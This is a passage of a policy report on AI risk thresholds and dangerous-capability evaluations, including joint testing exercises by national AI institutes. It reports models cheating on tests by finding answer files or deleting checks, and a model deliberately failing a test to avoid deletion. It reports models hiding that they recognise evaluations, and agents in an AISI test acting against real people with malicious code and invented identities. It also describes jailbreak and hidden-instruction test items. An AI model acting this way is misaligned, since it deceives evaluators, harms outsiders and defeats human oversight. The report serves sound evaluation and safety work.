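- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposed that AI systems had crossed two capability thresholds. The first was raising the share of science and engineering graduates able to make an influenza virus in a controlled trial from about 1% to 11%. The second was helping graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judged satisfactory. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

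| | Without help from AI | With AI past both thresholds and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The increase of 12,000 expected deaths is equivalent to about $100 billion a year, using the value of a life that Righetti took from US government guidance. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that wants to stay below a risk threshold of $100 billion can work back from it to decide which trial to run and what result should worry it.

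Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000, which is fairly close to Righetti's estimate. But they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate, and the two regulators in the invented example disagreed about much the same thing. Past cases of people seeking such weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti used as a comparison, suggested 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03 and assumed AI would double it, because more people might try if success looked more likely. Some reviewers gave estimates as high as 100 per million, although Righetti suspected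 they had misread the question.

Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical limit. Existing tests mostly measure whether AI can supply knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for some of the later, more physical stages of an attack. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000, is compatible with this judgment. It is enough to justify precautions, but if a law set the limit at 10,000 deaths, companies and regulators would argue over which end of the range to believe.

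### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in older industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues give the American aviation limit and the British nuclear limits, and Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American and French nuclear limits.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
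| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

An operator whose risk falls between the two British limits must keep reducing it until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth. This approach would suit frontier AI, because risk estimates are uncertain and a single limit would make the release decision depend heavily on them. A developer whose estimate fell between the limits could release its model only after adding every safeguard with a reasonable cost.

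Even these industries do not agree on what is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. The invented limit of 50 expected deaths a year would allow one extra attack that kills 1,000 people every 20 years, which is 500 times the frequency that the British rules treat as unacceptable. Many regulators set separate limits for events that kill many people at once, because averages make rare catastrophes look small, and an AI regulator should do the same.

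The American aviation limit is usable because the industry has records to check it against. Manufacturers run engines for thousands of hours, and airlines report faults from whole fleets. Reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, but engineers can estimate it by combining the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies, which will probably fail about as often next year as they did last year.

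Frontier AI risks are hard to estimate because there are few serious incidents to learn from, each new model differs from the last, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. Even for ordinary cybercrime, Murray and colleagues found little data on failed attacks, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Testing cannot fill this gap for very small probabilities. If a safeguard withstands 3,000 independent attempts to break it, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion attempts would take about three billion attempts without a failure, and real attackers would still try things that the testers had not. A developer that claimed today to meet an aviation-style limit would not have the evidence to support the claim.

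### Who should set the limit

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within that limit. Frontier AI companies mostly do both themselves.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 left this arrangement in place. Companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could express these thresholds as capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or conditions of use. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating how many deaths or how much damage it considers intolerable. Governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds for severe risk.

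OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, rules out releasing a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. GPT-5.5 reached that level for cyberattacks in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues count OpenAI's response as an example of a working commitment, because the company had set its criteria beforehand and published the results along with the new safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule and judged when the risks were low enough, so it could also have relaxed the rule without outside approval.

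Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough acceleration or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, days after METR published an outside review of the company's pace of research, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

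Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for the same danger, based on observed progress. Assessors would measure the rate of AI progress, establish the past trend, and check whether a new model breaks from it. An outsider could verify this more easily than a company's expectations, but the acceleration would already have begun by the time anyone measured it. Anthropic's rule allows earlier action, but another company with the same rule could avoid triggering it by forecasting slower progress. A common standard could use both triggers and require companies to publish their forecasts.

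Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Most of the people who would die in an attack are not the company's customers or shareholders. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger these people should accept in exchange for benefits that may go to others. Engineers can estimate the danger, but their expertise gives them no special authority to make that decision.

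It is harder to say which regulator should decide. In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency issues common safety standards but leaves the numerical limits to national authorities, so the French limit in the table can be ten times stricter than the American one. Most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the surrounding area, so each country can largely choose its own level of risk. But once one country permits the release of an open-weight model, the loosest limit effectively applies to everyone. National limits work somewhat better for models that companies host, since a company can block users in a particular country, but an attacker in a country with loose limits can still harm people in one with strict limits.

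### The dispute over common numbers

Vague wording is a strong reason to express risk thresholds in numbers. The start-up Magic says its cyber threshold is reached when a talented computer science student, with three months and $1 million of computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. One assessor might take this to mean 10% and another 50%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Magic's thresholds, including this one, at only 10% for expressing risk tolerance in numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion.

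Numerical estimates also help people see when risk is approaching a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for quantitative thresholds for this reason, even when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues add that measuring different dangers in the same unit can reveal that a company spends heavily on preventing one while neglecting a larger one.

Anterola and colleagues want the number to be a shared minimum that any company may exceed. They worry that when one company adopts a weak or unverifiable threshold, others come under pressure to match it.

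The main objection is that false precision is worse than none. A vague threshold is visibly vague, but a figure such as 9,800 expected deaths looks like a measurement. If the limit is 10,000, the company has a strong incentive to adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls just below it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, and the wide ranges in the published models make it easy to act on. A regulator would then be checking the company's arithmetic instead of whether its assumptions were sensible.

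Supporters reply that refusing to use numbers only hides the guesswork. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do if one says "low" and another says "moderate". The two regulators in the invented example would not have learned that they disagreed about the number of groups if they had reported only their conclusions.

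Numerical risk estimates help expose assumptions and choose where to set capability thresholds, but they are not yet good enough to determine by themselves whether to release a model. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions, but capability thresholds should be the main basis for them.

A shared numerical limit is easier to defend when it refers to something testers can count. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, any model able to complete the 32-step simulated attack within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this line in April 2026. To avoid depending on one lucky run, the researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success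 is enough to meet this requirement, so a lucky run could still trigger the safeguards. Requiring two successes in a fixed number of attempts would be a simple fix.

### What a common standard could require now

A standard could not yet impose one limit on deaths or damage for every country, because governments have not agreed on one and nobody could reliably check compliance. It could require each developer to do the following for the most serious misuse risks:

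- state a risk threshold, and the capability threshold derived from it, before testing the model;
- publish the main steps of the risk model, leaving out details that would help an attacker;
- use a baseline with a fixed date;
- give a range for each factor and its source, whether that is a test, incident data or expert judgement;
- say in advance which point in the final range it will compare with the limit.

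The last requirement can greatly change the figure a company compares with its limit. In Righetti's model, the central estimate is 14,000 deaths, but a company that wants to be 95% sure of staying within its limit has to use 305,000.

Developers should also report how much the most uncertain factor would have to change to alter the decision. In the invented example, the AI system adds two expected deaths for each group that attempts the attack, so it exceeds the limit of 50 if there are more than 25 groups. The regulators can see this without agreeing on whether the true number is 5 or 50. An intelligence agency could tell them whether the number is above or below 25 without revealing which groups it is watching.

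## Evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Evaluators test this by giving the model tasks and scoring the results, and their choice of tasks, settings and scoring rules can determine whether they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published an agreed procedure for making these choices, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that software grades without a person judging each answer. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, but developers can follow the same steps.

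### From San Diego to Seoul

The work began in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the other members and people from industry in San Diego. On 30 January 2026, CAISI's parent body, NIST, released a draft guide of its own, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

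In February the Network published what its members had agreed on so far. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the Network in 2026, summarised the agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The summary lists eight areas of consensus, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, stated uncertainty and headline findings that non-specialists can understand. It also lists five open questions: whether evaluations need a risk model, what to prioritise when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models.

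The members finished the procedure in time for a July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore, Canada and France published companion posts on systems, secrecy and priorities, but no companion post covers risk models or report templates. The process took about seven months, compared with two or three years for a formal standard.

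Some of that speed came from building on the American draft. The Network's text follows the first two parts of NIST AI 800-2 and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail, although its bibliography cites the January version, which NIST may still change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the consensus as a reflection of CAISI's own work and says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Most of the advice is equally sound regardless of its origin, but ISO delegations from other countries may want to know where it came from. In February the members also agreed, as one of eight areas of consensus, that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place, but the July text contains no procedure for doing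 so.

The Network notes that an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if the score reflects the model's performance and not a fault in the test. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get a similar result. The Network's steps for debugging tests, making conditions realistic and keeping records serve these ends, so an evaluator who follows them will produce much of the evidence the Code requires.

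### Deciding what to measure

Evaluators first write down why they are running the test. They might want to compare several models for a buyer, or find out whether one model would help criminals attack computer networks, and these purposes require different tests. France's evaluation institute suggests naming the decision that the result will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. If no result would change the decision, there is no need to pay for the test.

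The evaluators then define the ability they want to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. For the coding model from earlier sections, this could be the ability to break into a small company's network from the public internet without human help, which is more precise than "hacking ability". The evaluators should list what the definition leaves out, such as tricking employees, and measure the ability's components separately. A model that finds software flaws easily but gets stuck once inside the network is a different problem from one with the opposite pattern, even if their overall scores are the same.

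The definition also helps evaluators check construct validity, which is whether the test measures what they intend to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on network security mostly tests knowledge. It might predict who can break into a network, but someone has to show that it does. The Network warns that automated grading encourages evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a computer to score, so they should decide deliberately whether to automate. If they automate, they should compare the automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

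### Choosing and vetting a benchmark

The procedure assumes evaluators will use existing tests. The Network advises them to survey the public benchmarks, read some of the questions themselves and record what each benchmark claims to measure. They should also look for a human baseline, because a score of 10% means little unless they know how specialists score on the same questions.

Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen very quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range, or simulated network, that AISI had built. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold if the threshold is below the top of the test's scale, but not how far past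 it the model is or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Another problem is contamination, in which test questions leak into training data. Keeping the questions or answers private makes this less likely. NIST has gone further with a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme was due to start in the summer of 2026 with a few models and tasks, and that NIST cautioned against reading too much into the first results.

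Sometimes no existing benchmark fits, and the Network gives no advice on building a new one. However, in August NIST released a draft method for designing custom evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Identical conditions or each model's best performance

The evaluators next design the protocol, which fixes the questions, the wording of the prompts, the settings and the scoring. They want to compare models fairly, which favors giving every model the same prompt and the same time, but they also want to learn what a skilled user could get from each model. These aims conflict because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and lower its score.

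The Network deals with part of the conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. The scoring should always be the same, but whether the prompts and settings should be depends on the purpose. An evaluator comparing how well a particular prompt works on different models has to keep it the same, while one testing what a model is capable of has to adapt the prompt to that model.

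For dangerous capabilities, the second purpose usually matters more, because attackers will keep trying after a prompt fails. But results from adapted tests are harder to compare. If one institute spends a month testing a model and another spends two days, the difference in their scores may reflect the difference in effort.

The best compromise is probably to report two scores. Evaluators would run the test once under common conditions, so that other institutes can compare the result, and then again after adapting it to the model. The second score would determine whether the model had crossed a threshold. Testing twice costs more, so an institute with little money could start with the common test and adapt it only for models that come reasonably close to the threshold.

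### Drawing out what the model can do

Adapting the test to the model is capability elicitation, and evaluators should record each change they make and how it moves the score. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about two to five questions, for looking closely at how the model responds;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
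- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning.

The Network says one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation is failing to keep the final questions separate from those used to choose prompts. Suppose evaluators try 50 prompts on the same 200 questions, and each prompt gives the model a 62% chance of answering any question correctly. The best prompt would be expected to score about 70% by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about eight points, because the same prompt would tend to score about 62% on fresh questions.

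A model's settings can affect its test results as much as the prompts do. Reasoning effort controls how much work a model does before it answers, and more effort usually improves the score but costs more. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power during a test changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. Two companies offering the same model may also run it differently, for example by compressing its weights to save money. Evaluators also have to report whether the safeguards were on, since a refusal to answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

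The rule for combining repeated attempts can greatly change a model's score. A model that solves each task in 30% of its attempts scores 30% if evaluators average the attempts. With five attempts per task, it scores about 83% if one success is enough to count the task as solved, but only about 16% if a majority must succeed. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so the 83% figure is more relevant to that risk. Either of the other two figures is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether the model will reliably repair its software.

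### How many questions are enough

Suppose two institutes test the same model on 200 questions each, drawn separately from one large pool. One reports a score of 62% and the other 70%. Each score depends partly on which questions the institute drew, so the difference does not by itself show that the second institute elicited more of the model's capability.

The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. For these scores it is

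√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.7 standard errors. If the two institutes' methods were equally good, they would still see a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 17 points, so chance could explain the gap, but so could a large difference in method.

A bigger test would help. With 200 questions each, the institutes have only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level. To raise that chance, which statisticians call power, to 80%, each institute needs about 550 questions:

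(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.08² ≈ 550.

This conflicts with the three-way split. If an institute has 200 questions and keeps 30% for the final score, only 60 count towards that score, and the standard error of the difference rises to 8.6 points. To keep 550 for the final score, it would need more than 1,800 in total. Many dangerous-capability benchmarks are far smaller, such as Cybench, which has 40 puzzles. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more than the share.

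The institutes can compare their set-ups more precisely, without writing more questions, if they both use the same 200. Neither can then happen to get harder questions, and they can compare results question by question. Suppose that the first institute's set-up succeeds on 10 questions where the second's fails, and the second's succeeds on 26 where the first's fails. The scores are still 62% and 70%, but if the set-ups were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 26 would occur only about 1% of the time. The institutes would then have good reason to look for a difference in their methods. Running each question several times also helps, because models do not always give the same answer, but five runs of 200 questions are less informative than 1,000 different questions.

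Evaluators have better statistical tools than these simple formulas. NIST AI 800-3 applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the scores of 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases these models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. AISI has released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which leaves more money for questions where the result is still unclear.

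### Running the test and finding its faults

The Network advises evaluators to check that everything works on a few questions before gradually increasing the size of the run. They should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also label each run as a trial or a final test, so that nobody later mistakes a trial for a result.

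An average score can hide serious faults in an evaluation. The model may have misunderstood the instructions or given correct answers in the wrong format. The provider may also have been running a weakened version of the model. Evaluators can sometimes notice this by comparing a few answers with the developer's published scores. To find such faults, people have to read the transcripts, especially those of failed or strange runs. Another AI model can search thousands of transcripts faster, but evaluators should check a sample of its findings by hand.

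Models also cheat on evaluations by looking up answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, or deleting the checks they are failing. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Cheating makes scores misleading because the model did not solve the task, but breaking into the place where the answers are kept may itself be a dangerous skill. Evaluators should therefore report runs with cheating separately instead of simply counting them as passes or failures.

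### Where evaluators have to look elsewhere

The Network's procedure is a good guide to question-and-answer tests, but frontier risks increasingly come from agents. It excludes most of the methods that evaluators use for those risks, although guidance exists for some of them:

- **Agents.** The Network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, and research papers by Rabanser and colleagues on reliability and by Zhu and colleagues on building rigorous agent benchmarks. Its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.
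- **Red teaming of safeguards.** The Network names no guide, but AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025 and followed them with a worked example.
- **Tendencies.** The Network again names no guide. AISI has published its own methods for testing whether models would sabotage safety research.
- **Human uplift studies.** These compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. The Network recommends suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation.
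- **Whole systems.** Singapore's institute explains how to identify relevant risks, build realistic test environments and combine automatic grading with human judgement.

Interpretation of results is also outside the Network's scope, even though the third part of NIST's draft covers analysis and reporting. This is a serious omission because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a model has at least that much ability, while failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

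It is also unclear how far a result applies to other situations. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but this does not mean that it will succeed in 60% of real attacks. Evaluators need a risk model to infer real-world success from test scores, and risk modelling is still one of the Network's open questions. A risk model is necessary when a test decides whether a company may release a model, though not for general comparisons between models.

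### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in tests much as it would in use, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One difficulty is that models suspect they are being tested.

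A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can distort the result in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out the correct answers but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This would make a model look safer than it is in a test of dangerous capabilities. A model might also behave well in a test of its tendencies only because it suspects that someone is watching.

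Evaluators cannot rely on a model to disclose that it recognizes an evaluation. In AISI tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, and adds that a model may be aware without expressing it. Measuring unexpressed awareness is still a research problem.

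More realistic tests should help, but they are difficult to build. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite the staff's precautions. Until better methods exist, a clean result from a tendency test should count for very little on its own. A high score for a dangerous capability is still reliable if the model did not cheat, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

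### When agents under test acted against real people

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, five days after AISI announced the Network's guidance, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a hacking challenge that staff had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

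Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often such a model would act this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full ability. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

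Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. The staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. AISI also had a warning from its July study of cheating, which described a model that faced an accidentally unsolvable task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test infrastructure. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

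AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, but by 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly, and staff must justify granting it. It monitors tests while they run to try to block actions outside their scope. It also designs each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, which includes checking that the intended solution works.

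Other evaluators have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own that summer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents in a third-party evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it short-lived credentials and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's experience supports that advice.

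These precautions can make a test less informative. An agent without internet access cannot download the tools that a human attacker would use, so its score may be too low. Unusual restrictions might also make the agent more likely to suspect a test. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by copying useful websites and tools into the closed environment. If they cannot, they should accept the lower score and report that it may be too low rather than relax the precautions, because the public never agreed to take part in the test.

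### What evaluators could agree on now

AISI wants the best practice that it is developing with industry to inform formal standards later, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Parts of the Network's procedure are ready for this. A standard could require evaluators to:

- write down the purpose of the test, the ability it measures and the decision it will inform before they run it;
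- report one score under common conditions and another after elicitation, using questions that they did not use for tuning;
- state the number of questions and attempts, the limit on computing power, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error;
- keep the logs, have a person read a sample and report any signs of cheating or test awareness;
- restrict and monitor agents while a test runs, and try out the shutdown procedure first.

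An assessor could check most of this from records, but not how hard the evaluators tried. To check their effort, a standard could require that an independent team get a fixed number of days to try to improve on the developer's score. If the team beats it easily, the developer should have to repeat the evaluation before using the result to justify a release.

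## What countries learned by running the same tests together

Members of the Network tested models together three times before writing their July 2026 guidance. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still useful as evidence of how much a score depends on who runs the test, in which language and with which settings.

Each exercise accompanied a meeting of the Network, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the table, "AI judge" means a language model that grades another model's output.

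| | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan and Australia (safeguards); United Kingdom (hacking) | Singapore, France and South Korea (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models |
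| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 safeguard prompts per language; 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 cybersecurity prompts | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 for safeguards | 9 for leaks and fraud |
| Graders | Software | One AI judge and people, for safeguards | Two AI judges and people, for leaks and fraud |

Canada and Kenya also took part in the second and third exercises, mainly by translating tasks, grading answers and analysing results. The United States helped analyse the hacking results for Paris but was not among the nine participants in the third exercise.

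### Three institutes, one model

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They knew the benchmark was probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to compare their methods (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

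The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to different limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British score of 94.8%. Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about 60% of the mistakes it first recorded came from the test rather than the model's mathematics.

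The institutes noticed the fault only because they had set up the test separately. If all three had copied Singapore's set-up, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90%, and nobody would have looked for a problem.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the gap came from differences in prompting, not from errors that debugging could fix. The British institute reported 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%. These scores combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions.

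The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were always in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

### Comparing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The full English set had 251 attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers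 checked them. Some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran both models in every language, and people who knew each language then marked every response as acceptable or not.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Other languages mostly scored a little lower than English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The gaps were much larger for particular attacks than on average. In the Japanese team's own tests, jailbreaking succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

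A response could also count as safe because the model misunderstood the request. One French prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a hidden question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country. A more capable model might have decoded the question correctly and failed the test.

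Language was hard to keep constant. When graders in Canada tested Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Laws also differ between countries. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada. Literal translation can therefore change what a prompt tests, and Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and references to each culture.

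The British-led hacking tests for Paris used Cybench and a private French benchmark, with ten attempts at each item. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these tests, but it reports that members spent less time reconciling logs than in the first exercise because they had agreed beforehand on the prompts and on one piece of testing software, Britain's Inspect.

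### How the AI judge compared with people

The institutes hoped that an AI judge could do much of the grading, since few of them had enough people who could read Telugu or Farsi. Vij and colleagues found that the judge's labels differed from human labels 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Most often, the judge had passed a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice anyway.

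These percentages make the judge look better than it was at finding dangerous answers. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 800 responses, 400 from each model. People found 111 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of those. It raised no false alarms, so it agreed with people on acceptability about 93% of the time while missing more than half of the bad responses. When most responses are safe, a judge can get a high agreement rate by passing nearly everything.

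The true agreement may have been lower still, because the human graders could see the judge's verdicts. The third exercise kept those verdicts off the main grading sheet. Human graders were not perfectly consistent either. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again, and French and English graders could read equivalent answers differently.

### Agents that leak information or commit fraud

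By the third exercise, members were testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used tasks from public benchmarks and ten new ones from Kenya. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or website with hidden malicious instructions. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in one of the posts the agent was supposed to publish.

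The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. These rates were much lower than in the second exercise, but they do not prove the models were far less safe as agents, because technical failures also lowered the rates. An agent passed an innocent task only if it completed the task or asked a sensible question, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

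Lack of skill could also raise the score. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A single pass rate could not separate these effects, so the French team wanted results for each type of task.

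Translation was harder than in the second exercise because each agent came with about 130 simulated tools. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's data, the tool could fail, and the agent would get a lower score because of the translator's mistake. The teams had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. They could not test every translated function.

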